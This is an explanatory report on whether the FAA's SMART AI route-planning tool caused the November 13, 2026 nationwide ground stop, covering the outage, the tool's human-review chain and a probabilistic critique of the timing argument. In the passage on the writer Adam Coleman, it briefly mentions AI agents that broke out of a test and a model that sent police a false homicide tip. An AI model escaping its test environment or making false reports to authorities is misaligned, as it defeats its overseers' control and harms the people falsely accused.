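# Did the FAA's SMART AI tool cause the nationwide ground stop of November 13, 2026?

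## What happened on November 13, 2026?

On the afternoon of Friday, November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at airports across the country for more than four hours because of a communications failure. Three days earlier, the agency had extended SMART, an AI tool that recommends ways to route air traffic, to all 22 of the centers that direct planes between airports. Because of the timing, many people asked whether the tool had caused the failure.

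### Ground stops and who orders them

A ground stop is an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. Flights already in the air continue to a landing. Under the FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, part of the agency's rules for air traffic facilities, the order can be limited to flights bound for one airport, flights entering one block of airspace or aircraft of a certain category. It overrides every other measure for managing traffic, and no aircraft it covers may leave without the approval of the office that issued it. Because few measures are more restrictive, managers must consider milder ones first. They may use a ground stop when a runway closes, when storms block the available routes, when planes would otherwise have to circle for a long time, or when a facility can no longer fully control its traffic "due to unforeseen circumstances". The last of these is closest to what happened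 on November 13.

A single facility can hold departures on its own authority if the problem is wholly within its area and is expected to pass within 30 minutes. Wider stops and any extensions have to go through the FAA command center, the office near Washington that balances traffic across the whole system. Confusingly, the FAA calls the command center's own orders "national" ground stops, even when they concern a single airport. On the evening of November 25, for example, the command center held flights to Miami because of a disabled aircraft. The order applied to departures from the areas of eight en route centers for a planned hour and a half, according to the FAA's *ATCSCC Advisory* (2026). Such orders are routine. The FAA's *Current Operations Plan Advisory* (2026) for September 14, a day of widespread thunderstorms, listed possible ground stops at eleven airports from Newark to San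 Diego.

Nationwide ground stops are far rarer. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the FAA issued only one before November 13, 2026, in January 2023.

### How the FAA divides the work

Three groups of controllers guide a flight. Airport towers, of which the country has more than 500, direct takeoffs and landings. Approach control facilities take over as the plane climbs away from the airport, and en route centers (Air Route Traffic Control Centers) then direct it through the middle of the flight. The order reverses as the plane descends. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) cites an estimate by Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, that the centers handle flights above about 10,000 feet.

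Each controller at a center watches a radar display and is responsible for one piece of airspace. When a plane nears the edge of that airspace, the controller makes sure it appears on the next controller's screen before handing over radio contact with the pilot. A coast-to-coast flight goes through many of these handoffs, at several centers, so trouble at one center can disrupt flights that took off far outside its airspace. The command center's staff manage the overall flow of traffic and leave the steering of individual planes to the controllers.

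Controllers use two computer systems to see and direct aircraft. ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization) serves the en route centers, and STARS (Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System) serves the airspace around airports. Both turn radar data into the picture on the controller's screen. The radars and radio antennas may be far from the controller. To talk to a plane hundreds of miles away, a controller has to use a remote radio site within range of the aircraft.

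The FAA telecommunications network, which the contractor L3Harris runs for the agency, connects these places through lines, switches and routers. It carries radar data from the radar site to the center, and voice in both directions between the controller and the radio site. Some routine instructions now go to the cockpit as text messages, under a program that the FAA is still rolling out, but controllers continue to rely on voice. If the network fails, ERAM can be working perfectly while the controller using it has a stale or broken radar picture and cannot reach pilots by radio.

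### From 3:30 to 8:15 p.m.

The FAA "experienced a technical problem" at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a question-and-answer page the agency published afterwards. Controllers began to get unreliable radar data and unreliable radio contact with planes. The ground stop took effect at about 3:54.

The command center's advisory cited "extraordinary circumstances" and "reasons of safety". All departing traffic was to stay on the ground "until further notice", and the FAA would decide case by case about international flights already on their way to the United States. *FAA issues rare national ground stop due to "extraordinary" circumstance* (Commander, 2026) published this wording at 4:21 p.m., along with a post on X by Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA. Duffy wrote of a "communication issue" and said technicians were investigating.

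More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and they kept flying. Unlike on September 11, controllers did not tell planes to land at once, and pilots could probably still talk to controllers at airports, Steve Arroyo, an aviation safety expert and former United Airlines pilot, told Funk (2026) in *Flights halted at airports across US due to air traffic control communications*. Arroyo said the other planes were held because no one should send up more while controllers might be unable to talk to them.

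At a White House briefing that evening, Duffy described the loss of contact as "inconsistency in the data from the radars and our communication with airplanes". Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported from the same briefing that the FAA never lost radar or communications completely. The FAA later said as well that some radar feeds and some radio frequencies stayed available throughout. Both accounts come from the government, which had good reason to reassure travelers, but they are at least consistent with the safe landing of all the aircraft aloft. Pilots also had fallbacks. R. John Hansman, an aeronautics professor at MIT, told Bohrer and D'Innocenzio that pilots can talk to one another by radio, that onboard equipment shows them nearby aircraft, and that a tower without a working radio can signal with beams of light.

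The stop exempted medical flights, critical cargo and law enforcement, according to Duffy, and the FAA's later list also included military flights. All other departures were held into the evening. Planes already in the air could land, but at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m., according to figures from the aviation data company Cirium that Ryan cited.

The FAA lifted the order at 8:15 p.m., after about four hours and 21 minutes. It was the longest nationwide stop since September 2001. Some early reports gave the length as nearly five hours, which is about right only when counting from the first instability at 3:30 p.m.

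The stop of January 2023 was much shorter. It originated in the Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM) system, which warns pilots and airports of hazards such as closed runways. *NOTAM System Outage Halts U.S. Flights* (O'Connor) described the events as they were understood that day. The system began malfunctioning on a Tuesday afternoon, and the FAA found a corrupted file in both the main version and the backup. Technicians decided to restart the system early the next morning. The restart took longer than they expected, so the agency halted all departures at 7:30 a.m. and lifted the halt by 9. By 10 a.m. the outage had delayed an estimated 5,000 commercial flights.

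The 2023 failure also raised fears of a cyberattack, but the FAA later determined that contract workers had deleted critical files, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). In 2026 controllers could not count on seeing planes or speaking to them, a more serious loss than in 2023, when pilots could not count on getting their hazard notices before takeoff. The 2026 stop also lasted almost three times as long.

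### How many centers, how many flights

Officials gave different accounts of how many en route centers the failure affected. Duffy posted on Friday afternoon that it affected "all" of them, while the FAA wrote "multiple" in its first statement. On Saturday the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told reporters that the instability had reached as many as 17 of the 22 centers, and the agency also used 17 in its later written account. Seventeen is the better figure because Duffy was writing while technicians were still trying to find out what was wrong, and Bedford spoke after they had had a night to check.

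Officials called the gaps "intermittent", and McCormick described the event as a rolling outage, a kind that can affect centers unpredictably, so the 17 centers were not necessarily all down at once. This may help explain why the FAA stopped departures everywhere, including in the areas of the five centers that stayed stable. A plane leaving one of those areas could have flown into a troubled one within the hour, and nobody could be sure which center would have trouble next. Hansman also stressed that the November fault "propagated around the country". An earlier fault, in September 2026, stayed local to Newark's airport, which lost radar communications for a time after railroad workers accidentally cut a backup fiber line. The FAA had to cancel hundreds of flights there.

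The number of cancellations is less certain. The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but warned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Major airlines accounted for 9,082, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Tallies 12,462 Flight Cancellations Amid U.S. Network Disruption* (2026), which leaves 3,380 for other operators. Press figures for Friday alone were lower, at nearly 10,000. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Over 22,000 US Flights Canceled or Delayed After FAA Ground Stop* (2026) took one such figure, along with a count of 7,000 delays, from a post on X, so those numbers deserve less weight than an official tally.

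The two totals probably do not measure the same thing. The FAA may have counted cancellations beyond Friday, since on Saturday morning ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026) put the total for Friday and Saturday at more than 12,500, very close to the FAA's number. The press tally may also be lower because it left out some smaller operators. Neither explanation is certain, and the figure of 12,462 is best read as the size of the whole disruption, including some cancellations that would have happened on any November weekend. Kruesi's *US air travel should normalize Sunday after ground stop triggers mass cancellations* (2026) reports a similar independent estimate from Andrew Charlton, an aviation consultant, that the stop affected about a quarter of the country's 45,000 daily flights, or roughly 11,000.

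### The weekend

Planes and crews were still out of place after the order was lifted. Charlton explained that an airliner may fly several legs in a day, so one that misses its first departure also misses every later one, and that long-haul flights make the problem worse. Only a limited number of domestic flights left on Friday night after 8:15. Duffy said that larger charter flights, with 60 to 100 passengers, would go ahead of smaller private aircraft as traffic resumed.

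Travelers spent much of the evening waiting. One passenger told the Associated Press of sitting for more than five hours on a plane that had landed in Los Angeles but had no gate, according to ABC News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026). Another spent four hours on the tarmac in Charlotte, then paid $100 for a ride to a hotel. Auburn University's football team took a bus instead of flying to its game in Mississippi, which started more than four hours late.

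By early Saturday, airlines had canceled more than 2,500 of that day's roughly 41,000 scheduled US flights, and they expected the total to reach 4,000 to 5,000. Bedford said that day that the "worst is behind us" and predicted normal service by the end of Sunday. *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) reported that on Sunday the flight-tracking site FlightAware still showed more than 1,400 cancellations of flights within, into or out of the United States. Duffy told ABC News the same day that he expected airlines to return to full schedules on Monday.

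## What is SMART, and what can it do?

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is planning software. It forecasts where traffic will exceed the capacity of the airspace or an airport, and it recommends changes, such as a different route, that people can accept or refuse. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a fact sheet from before the launch, describes a cloud-based "planning layer" that works alongside the agency's existing systems. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. None of the functions on the fact sheet involves carrying radar data or radio calls, both of which became unreliable on November 13.

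### From 200 data streams to a recommendation

Most of the information SMART uses already existed. According to *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's announcement of the contract for the tool, the agency kept this information in separate systems, so staff often had to consult many screens and spreadsheets. Airlines and the agency also planned from different data and on different timelines, and their plans could conflict without anyone noticing until a plane was at the gate, taxiing or already in the air.

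*FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported at the launch that SMART combines about 200 data streams. These include weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity, traffic flow and controller staffing. Staffing matters because airspace with too few controllers can handle fewer planes, even in clear weather.

The software then compares demand with capacity. Demand is the number of flights due to reach an airport or piece of airspace in a given period, and capacity is the number that the airport or airspace can handle. Suppose 40 flights are due to cross a piece of airspace between 5 and 6 p.m., but approaching storms will cut its capacity to 30. Unless something changes, ten flights will have to wait on the ground, circle, or reroute at short notice. A forecast made at 2 p.m. gives managers at least three hours to deal with those ten. SMART updates its forecasts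 as conditions change.

Finally, the software produces a recommendation, which can be about a route, a schedule or the order of arrivals at an airport, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The FAA says the tool also helps manage airspace closures and ground stops, according to Hurt's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). SMART can therefore advise on ground stops but cannot order them.

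The FAA also wants to use the tool for long-range planning. In its June announcement, it promised to spot delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", and Flying, an aviation magazine, put the limit at six months. At that range, the remedy would be to reschedule flights. Airlines guard their timetables closely, and Bedford has said that SMART is not meant to "nationalise" them, according to the headline of CAPA's *FAA Administrator*. The trial results the FAA gave reporters in November cover only short-range use, mostly same-day reroutes around weather and traffic.

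The first version was also limited by altitude. Flying's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* reported a plan to begin with en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, which would have excluded the en route centers' lower airspace and the airspace around airports.

### Who can refuse a recommendation

Suppose a line of thunderstorms with gaps of clear air lies between Florida and Texas. If traffic managers block off the whole area as one large rectangle, they also close the gaps, and a flight from Tampa to Dallas has to go around the area or wait. SMART can model the weather in finer detail and look for a gap that should still be usable when the plane arrives. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told Hurt that the older system often ruled out flying where better weather information now shows that planes can fly.

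A recommendation to send the Tampa flight through a gap would go first to a team of FAA specialists in the Washington area. The agency told Ars Technica that this team validates recommendations before passing them on, so it can reject one. Hurt says recommendations go first to the FAA command center. The two accounts are consistent if the specialists work at the command center or alongside its staff.

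If the specialists approve the route, the command center can forward it to the local facilities that would handle the flight. Controllers there can decline it, for instance because they are short of staff that hour or have just heard from pilots that the gap is closing. They seem to be able to decline in practice as well. Delta Air Lines told Hurt that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations on November 4.

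The airline decides last, and it can also refuse. Its dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, hold FAA licenses and share legal responsibility for a flight's safety with the pilots, according to Fortune (2021). A dispatcher might prefer the long way around because the aircraft has plenty of fuel and the gap looks narrow. The Tampa flight takes the new route only if the specialists, the local controllers and the airline all agree. Otherwise it keeps its existing plan.

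In announcing the first deployment, the FAA wrote that SMART "cannot be used to replace the critical role air traffic controllers play" or to take control of an aircraft. Duffy said "hell no" to the idea of AI managing the airspace in place of a controller, according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*. The FAA and Duffy had a program to promote, but the president of the controllers' union, who had more reason to be wary, described the same division of labor in April: "Humans will separate airplanes", according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*.

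Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes SMART, described his products similarly in a 2025 podcast quoted in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). He said the software supplies a "predictive picture" and users make the decisions.

It is less clear how closely people check each recommendation. The fact sheet and the June announcement do not specify how much time a specialist has, or what the screen shows about the reasons for a proposed route. It is also less clear whether airlines can refuse changes to their schedules. The June announcement describes managers at the command center using the new software "to adjust flight schedules and trajectories". It promises "collaborative decision-making" but does not mention an airline's right to decline. PhocusWire, a travel industry news site, quoted a prediction that there may sometimes be fewer flights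 to choose from, because airlines would not be allowed to schedule them in areas that cannot handle the weather.

### What kind of AI it uses

The FAA has published little about the AI itself. Its fact sheet says "Using AI" and then lists what the tool analyzes. The June announcement mentions "real-time predictive modeling", but as a feature of Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), the larger system that includes SMART.

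On its website, the developer, ASI, advertises AI that models the physical world and simulates "what happens next". According to a company description attached to an essay by Buckendorf, an earlier product for airlines, Flyways, uses "advanced simulations and predictive analytics" based on data from more than 100 sources. This suggests that SMART combines forecasting models with simulation. To recommend one route over another, it presumably also needs optimization, meaning a search for the option that scores best on measures such as flight time, fuel and congestion.

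Neither the FAA's documents nor the company's descriptions of its technology mention a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The FAA does use such models in a separate project. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the agency was beginning to use them, along with other machine learning, to scan incident reports and other data for signs of risk at airports that serve both airplanes and helicopters. SMART could still contain a language model in a minor role, such as wording its recommendations, but there is no public evidence that it does.

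The fact sheet and the June announcement also do not identify the models or the data used to train them, and they give no error rates for the forecasts. They do not explain how the software weighs one airline's fuel bill against delays for everyone else, or whether it indicates its confidence to the reviewers. An outside expert could not judge the quality of the recommendations from these documents.

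### The company

Air Space Intelligence (ASI) is a Boston company that sells software for aviation, defense, energy and logistics. It denies that its tool had any part in the ground stop. ASI says its customers include Alaska Airlines, Delta Air Lines, United Airlines, the utility National Grid and the US military, and that its investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Buckendorf, a co-founder, had worked for a self-driving car company. According to TIME, he got the idea for Flyways while visiting an airline's dispatch center. He had expected something futuristic but found dispatchers working from paper printouts and decoding strings of letters and numbers to learn the wind speed. He thought technology that steers cars around traffic jams could do something similar for planes.

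Alaska Airlines ran the first big test of Flyways, a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Its dispatchers accepted 32% of the software's suggestions, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of an aerospace engineers' society. The airline then licensed Flyways and used it for all its flights in the lower 48 states. Alaska Airlines' Bret Peyton told OPB that it took a while to convince skeptical dispatchers that Flyways was "a decision-making aid, and not a tool that's going to run rogue", but that they came around quickly once they saw results.

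Flying reported in June 2026 that ASI claims Flyways already manages more than 40% of US air traffic. "Manages" overstates the software's role, since it makes suggestions to dispatchers, and the figure probably reflects the share of flights that ASI's customers operate. Still, major airlines had used Flyways for years. Buckendorf had argued in his essay that the government should ask suppliers to show how their products already solve air traffic problems, instead of asking how a product fits a specification. After ASI won the contract, he praised the FAA for choosing "commercially proven technology".

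Airlines' experience with the tool does not prove that it will work for the whole country, a doubt that OPB also reported. An airline's dispatchers look for the best routes for their own flights, but the FAA has to consider every flight at once, and only a limited number of planes can fit through a gap in a storm. A shortcut that is good advice for one flight can create a new bottleneck if 30 flights get the same advice.

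### The contract

The FAA announced on June 22, 2026 that it had chosen ASI, and Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026) gave the terms as $875 million over 12 years, or about $73 million a year on average. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, made clear that the contract covers both SMART and FMDS, which is to become the command center's main software. News reports often treat the full amount as the price of SMART, but the June announcement gives no separate price for it.

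FMDS is the larger and slower project. According to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, it will replace the Traffic Flow Management System, the aging software the FAA now uses to balance traffic, over about five years. Once FMDS is running, SMART will draw on its data. SMART went into use in all 22 centers' airspace less than five months into the 12-year contract, so it was presumably still working alongside the old system in November 2026.

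Reports differ on how many companies competed against ASI. The Air Current, a subscription aviation news service, reported before the award that the FAA had brought in three companies to compete for SMART: ASI, the data analysis company Palantir and the French electronics group Thales. It also reported that Bedford was personally leading the project. OrangeSlices AI's *ASI beats out 11 to win $876M FAA Flow Management* (2026), from a site that follows federal contracts, says in its headline that ASI beat 11 others, but for the FMDS contract. The most likely explanation is that the FAA held a small contest for SMART and a wider one for FMDS, then gave both jobs to the same company. These reports name no rivals other than Palantir and Thales.

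The money is part of a $12.5 billion overhaul of air traffic control that the federal government began after a midair collision near Washington in January 2025. Duffy has asked for another $30 billion. Most of the better-known projects replace old equipment, including radars, radios and telecommunications lines, while SMART is meant to change how the FAA plans traffic.

### From Washington to all 22 centers

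The FAA began using SMART in the Washington and Baltimore area on September 21, 2026, three months after announcing the contract. In October it added the areas around Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. On November 10 it extended the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centers. *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reported that the agency aimed to reduce delays and, in some cases, shorten flights.

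The expansion was fast for a federal technology program. Pope (2026) noted in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* that the FAA went ahead even though members of Congress had asked for a pause in the Washington rollout. Duffy had earlier promised to "slow-roll" different parts of SMART. The FAA started region by region, but then expanded from four areas to the whole country in a single step.

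The public description of SMART suggests that its November 10 rollout at 22 sites required little new equipment. The software runs in the cloud, and its recommendations reach local facilities through the command center. Extending it to another center could therefore mean little more than including that center's airspace in the forecasts and sending recommendations to its staff. Some centers may have needed new connections or screens, but the fact sheet and the June announcement do not describe the installation.

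### The trial results

According to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by the time of the national expansion, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That adds up to 30 hours and just under 14,400 gallons. Guy told Hurt that the count was more than 200 flights, with the same averages, which would mean at least 33 hours and about 16,000 gallons.

The trial's 180 reroutes over 50 days average between three and four a day, in a country with about 45,000 daily flights. The comparison is a little unfair, because the trial covered one area at first and four later. But even a perfect result on so few flights could not have had much effect on national delays.

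The reroutes were also bunched together. Delta told Hurt that 29 of its flights in Atlanta accepted SMART's reroutes around weather on November 4, about a sixth of the FAA's 180. Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 recommendations that day. If each led to one rerouted flight, that area accounted for more than a quarter of the total in one day. The averages may therefore describe a few stormy days better than ordinary use, when there is less to gain from a new route.

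The FAA's best-known example is a flight from Tampa to Dallas that SMART made 42 minutes shorter. It may be the cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth that the agency described to The Dallas Morning News. According to Ars Technica, the newspaper noted that the FAA did not identify that flight and had not explained how the tool might have helped passenger flights there. Guy said another flight, one of those on November 4, saved an hour. These two flights account for at most 102 of the 1,800 minutes, and without them the average would still be about nine and a half minutes.

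The figures' main weakness is that they have no comparison group. Measuring a saving requires an assumption about what the flight would have done without SMART. The saving looks large compared with the longest detour around a closed block of airspace, but it may be small compared with the route an experienced traffic manager would have found anyway, because FAA staff were rerouting flights around storms long before SMART. Readers cannot tell from the published averages which alternative the FAA assumed. A fair test would compare flights routed with the tool's help to similar flights routed without it on similar days.

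They also leave out recommendations that people refused, and any delays that a rerouted plane caused other planes by taking up space on its new path. They don't include how often the congestion forecasts were right, which matters more for a planning tool than the best individual shortcuts.

The FAA was reporting on its own program, and Delta, which supplied the Atlanta figures, is a customer of ASI, so both also had an interest in good news. Their figures are still evidence that the tool was working and that people were acting on its advice. The 86% acceptance rate in Atlanta is far above the 32% at Alaska Airlines in 2020, but it comes from one day of bad weather. FAA facilities were also judging recommendations that specialists had already screened.

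## Why did people suspect SMART, and how much does the timing show?

SMART was already in the news when departures stopped. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) had reported the expansion the day before. On the morning of November 13, the technology site Slashdot posted the same news with the joking label "from the what-could-possibly-go-wrong dept." Anyone looking that afternoon for something new in air traffic control would have found SMART immediately.

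Some of the public also distrusted the tool from the start. When the FAA first switched it on in September, Raw Story's *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (2026) collected alarmed reactions, including technology video blogger Zack Nelson's prediction that "this isn't going to end well". Rose's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) described "rising public anxiety about AI". In October, House Democrats asked for an audit of the software.

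### The first evening's reports

The earliest stories accurately reported that the FAA had rolled out SMART days before the ground stop. Grace L. (2026) published *FAA AI Tool SMART Rolled Out Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop* on the entertainment site Baller Alert at 5:34 p.m. Eastern time, while departures were still on hold. She acknowledged that no official had connected the tool to the failure. TMZ (2026) followed at 5:56 with *FAA Rolled Out New A.I. Traffic Tool Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop*. TMZ opened with the timing, which it said was "raising some eyebrows", and mentioned only further down that there was "no evidence linking SMART to the shutdown".

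The New York Post ran a similar headline. O'Neill (2026), in *FAA launched new AI ‘SMART’ tool*, credited the Washington Times for the rollout date and described the tool in her opening paragraphs without blaming it. At 8:18 p.m., three minutes after the FAA lifted the stop, a reader reposted the story on the forum Free Republic under both "Conspiracy" and "Travel".

None of these headlines was false, but readers assume that a headline joins two events for a reason. A headline saying that the FAA grounded the country's flights days after the midterm elections would have been just as true. Nobody wrote one because nobody thought the elections could have caused the ground stop.

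The full headline of Tangermann (2026), *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, ended with "Was It a Coincidence?", but Tangermann wrote in the text that a connection "remains unclear". He also called the timing suspicious and warned that a "hallucinating AI model" could give a controller disastrous advice. That is a reasonable worry about AI in general, but it does not match what went wrong that day, when controllers had unreliable radar and radio and no one had reported bad advice.

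A few outlets presented the question as something closer to a finding. The newsletter Newshound News told subscribers in *FAA update* (2026) that "Their A.I. tool is suspect", relying largely on articles about the rollout that Gizmodo and Ars Technica had published the day before the stop. The summary of *WH* (2026), a story by the New York radio station 710 WOR, said that SMART "is being examined as a possible factor". This probably came from the White House briefing, where a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about the tool and he declined to rule it out. If so, the timing prompted the reporter's question, and the station then reported Mullin's answer as news that officials suspected the tool.

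The best-known statement of this suspicion came from Mary Schiavo, a CNN aviation analyst and former inspector general of the Transportation Department. She said on air that the SMART rollout and the outage were "just too much of a coincidence". As Grace L. reported it, her reasoning was that air traffic control still depends on a patchwork of old equipment and that new computer systems have a long history of trouble. Schiavo also said she did not know whether the two events were linked.

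*Company Behind FAA's New AI Tool Denies Link to Flight Chaos* (Gilmour, 2026) reports that speculation by television pundits prompted ASI to deny any connection. The story appeared at 6:59 p.m., so the suspicion had spread widely enough for ASI to deny it within about three hours of the ground stop. Gilmour also cited a report by The Air Current that the trouble began at the Chicago en route center before reaching those serving Boston, Washington, New York and Minneapolis. This sequence was a better clue than the rollout date because it suggested a fault spreading between facilities, whereas SMART had been in use for all 22 centers' airspace since Tuesday.

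Late that night, the writer Adam Coleman made the plainest case against SMART in *The AI Went Live Tuesday* (Coleman, 2026). He rejected Duffy's explanation that old routers and copper lines were to blame, because the copper had been old for 40 years. "What changed this week was the software," he wrote. He also listed recent incidents of AI systems misbehaving, such as agents that broke out of a test and a model that sent police a false tip about a homicide. He admitted that he could not prove SMART was responsible, but said officials could not prove it wasn't.

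Coleman was right that old equipment alone does not explain why the failure came on that Friday. Something must have set it off, but he wrongly assumed that only the software had changed.

### The week's other failures

The ground stop came during an unusually bad week for computer systems. Microsoft's email service began failing on Thursday, November 12, and the failure spread to files, video meetings and security tools. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects the company's status posts and press reports from those days. In one report, Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the failure "one of the biggest outages of all time". Microsoft had not yet explained the cause when the FAA stopped departures on Friday, which left plenty of room for speculation.

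Workday, whose software many employers use for payroll and timekeeping, also had an outage on Friday. On Sunday a rocket failed to deliver 40 Amazon internet satellites to orbit. *Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) described these events together but called them unrelated. *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages* (Matthews, 2026) reported more failures within days at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency. One incident was a confirmed cyberattack. Researchers found malicious code in scripts from the company Optimizely that were associated with 178 organizations, which made it easier to believe that the other failures were attacks too. Laura Loomer, a prominent supporter of President Trump, called all of it "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack" without offering evidence.

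The conservative commentator Benny Johnson made a similar claim about five events: the ground stop, the Microsoft outage, a weather radar outage, a ship collision near New Orleans and drone activity over an air base in England. Crosscheck's *Benny Johnson’s “Coordinated Attack” Claim* (2026) rated it false. The fact-checkers also rejected the idea that the National Weather Service had confirmed a nationwide radar outage that day. But they overstated their case by writing that each event had a confirmed independent cause, because the same page noted that nobody had publicly identified the origin of the drones.

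The rumors soon went beyond what had happened. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) traced warnings of a global blackout on November 17, which apparently grew out of a scheduled test of the national emergency alert system. One Facebook video with more than 57,000 likes suggested an "AI takeover" as a possible cause. No blackout occurred that day.

The strongest reason to look for a common cause was the resemblance between the Microsoft and FAA failures. Both involved overloaded equipment, and they began about a day apart, which Coleman described as "two overloads in 24 hours." But networks very commonly fail through overload, from many different causes, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a shared origin. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft outage LIVE* (2026) reported that by Friday night Microsoft had denied that its outage was linked to the grounding. Outlook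 India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) reported that the company later blamed a routine capacity upgrade that set off a cascade of server failures, with effects in at least 74 countries. Microsoft had little reason to invent that explanation, since it put the company at fault.

The other failures also fit poorly with the suspicion of SMART. The tool plans routes for American air traffic, so it could hardly have taken down email in 74 countries. If the email outage and the ground stop had shared a hidden cause, it would almost certainly have been something other than SMART. People who cited the whole week as grounds for suspecting SMART were combining the theory that SMART caused the ground stop with the competing theory that one hidden cause was behind all the failures.

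### The argument from timing

Without the other outages, the case against SMART rests on the dates. It can be set out in three steps:

1. On November 10 the FAA made a major change by extending SMART to the whole country.
2. Three days later, a rare failure stopped departures nationwide.
3. So the change probably caused the failure.

The first two statements are true. The third follows only if a failure so soon after a major change would be unlikely by chance, and that likelihood depends on which changes count as major.

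The following calculation is illustrative. The previous nationwide stop was on January 11, 2023, about 1,400 days earlier, and Fortune (2023) reported then that longtime aviation insiders could not recall a technology breakdown of that size. One stop in 1,400 days means that the chance of a stop on any given day is about 1 in 1,400. Suppose someone names one rollout in advance. The chance that an unrelated stop falls within the next three days is:

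3 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.002, or about 0.2%

The coincidence looks even less likely if the count starts after September 11, 2001. There were two ground stops in the roughly 9,200 days since then, which gives a chance of less than 0.1%.

Now start from the stop instead, and look back for something to blame. Assume that the FAA makes 50 notable changes a year, spread evenly over the calendar. The true number is not public, but 50 is plausible given the wider equipment overhaul, which the US Department of Transportation described as already under way when it announced SMART. The chance that any one change misses the three days before the stop is 362 in 365. The chance that at least one of the 50 falls in those three days is:

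1 − (362 ÷ 365)^50 ≈ 0.34, or about 34%

Both results are right because they measure different things. The 0.2% is the chance of a coincidence involving SMART, for someone who had picked SMART beforehand. The 34% is the chance that a given stop will closely follow some notable change, even if changes never cause stops. Nationwide stops are rare, which made the coincidence so striking, but their rarity doesn't affect the 34%.

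The second number matters because most people decided what to suspect after the stop. If the FAA had switched on a new radar system that Tuesday instead, the headlines on the evening of the stop would have been about the radar system. People would probably have been just as suspicious of a rollout five or seven days before the stop. Widening the window to a week raises the chance from 34% to about 62%.

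The 34% figure depends heavily on the assumption of 50 changes a year. With 10 a year, the chance of finding one in the three-day window is about 8%, and with 100 it is about 56%. The fair figure is somewhat lower than 34% because SMART was not a completely arbitrary choice. It was among the FAA's most publicized projects, and people had predicted trouble from it in September. But the predictions were vague. Nelson did not name a date or a kind of failure, so a near miss, a day of bad delays or a grounded airline would all have seemed to prove him right.

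SMART had already been part of one such coincidence. On September 21, the morning the FAA first switched it on, a cut fiber cable knocked out a radar facility in Philadelphia and halted flights at five northeastern airports. SMART is route-planning software and could not have cut the cable, even though its launch and the outage were closer together than the two events in November. Coleman mentioned the September outage as a further reason for suspicion, but it is better evidence of how little timing can show.

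### From coincidence to cause

Neither percentage is the probability that SMART caused the stop. A 0.2% chance of coincidence does not mean there is a 99.8% chance that the tool caused it. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, after trials in which a prosecutor treats the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence as the chance that the defendant is innocent.

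The 0.2% chance of a coincidence has to be compared with the chance that a rollout like this one would cause such a failure. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one in 100 rollouts of planning software would disrupt radar and radio across the country within three days. That 1% chance is about five times the chance of a coincidence, so SMART would be the better explanation by roughly five to one. If the true figure were one in 10,000, coincidence would be the better explanation by about 20 to one. The timing can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on how easily planning software can disturb the network that carries radar data and radio calls.

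Other recent changes would further weaken the case against SMART. Frank reported that a contractor was installing a new router at an FAA radio site on the day of the stop. If that work was at least as likely as SMART to disrupt communications, then SMART was probably not the cause, even on the pessimistic assumption of one in 100.

Still, it was sensible to ask about SMART, because changes to computer systems often break them. Microsoft's outage that same week followed an upgrade, and the FAA's own failure in 2023 followed a mistake by contract workers. *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on November 18 that the timing of the outages "can raise questions, and it should". He attributed them to "maintenance and technical changes". *Security officials tell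 Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) likewise reports that officials blamed routine maintenance and patching. If recent changes are the usual cause of outages, a large one made three days before the ground stop was worth checking. To show that SMART was responsible, engineers would have to find a way for its software to reach the communications network, and signs in the network's records that it had done so.

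## What did Homeland Security Secretary Mullin say?

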